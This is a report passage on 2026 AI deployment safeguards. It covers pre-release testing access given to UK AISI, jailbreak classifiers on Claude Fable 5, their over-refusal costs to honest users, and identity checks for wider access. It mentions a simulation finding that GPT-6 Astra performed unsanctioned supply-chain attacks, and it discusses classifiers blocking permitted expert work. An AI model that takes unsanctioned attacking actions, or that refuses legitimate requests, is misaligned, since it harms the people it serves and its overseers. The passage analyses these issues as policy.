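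Companies decide how much access to give and can withdraw it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic had not confirmed its reasons, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, with its cybersecurity classifiers turned off. But that test examined what the model would do without being told to, not whether someone could jailbreak it, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

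### Claude Fable 5 and the cost to honest users

Claude Fable 5's history in 2026 shows how pressure to stop jailbreaks can lead to blocking that affects many honest users. Anthropic released the model on June 9 with classifiers for dangerous subjects. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted it within days because of a cybersecurity jailbreak and lifted the restrictions on June 30. The model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how the classifier performs against attackers who adapt.

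Anthropic and outsiders have also disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreak severity. In its system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity", which does not rule out less severe ones.

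Independent evaluators measured how much the original safeguards reduced Fable 5's usefulness to users. When a classifier flagged a request, Fable 5 either refused it or passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the combined system scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions. When evaluators counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%. The weaker model therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions.

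The system handed about 8% of tasks to the weaker model in a broader set of tests, and about 35% in a test of long professional tasks. These rates are far higher than the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, partly because this system used different classifiers that covered more subjects, and partly because most people don't ask advanced science questions. A refusal rate for all traffic can look negligible even when biologists or security researchers find the product hard to use.

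In August, Anthropic reduced blocks on biology requests by about 85%, but still barred work with both peaceful and dangerous uses in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The Fable 5.1 system card says that the model's classifiers mistakenly block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, another current model.

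### Checking who the user is

Even a better classifier cannot distinguish an honest user from a malicious one who sends the same request. Companies can instead give wider access to users who prove who they are.

Anthropic offers Claude Mythos, the version of Fable without the same safeguards, only to trusted organizations. The public model can therefore block more borderline requests while approved specialists still get full answers. This arrangement does little for independent researchers or small companies that cannot get approval.

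Such checks would make the false claims in the Talos logs much less useful, but an attacker could still deceive the people who approve applications, steal an approved account or misuse an employer's legitimate access. There is little published evidence on how often the checks admit the wrong people.
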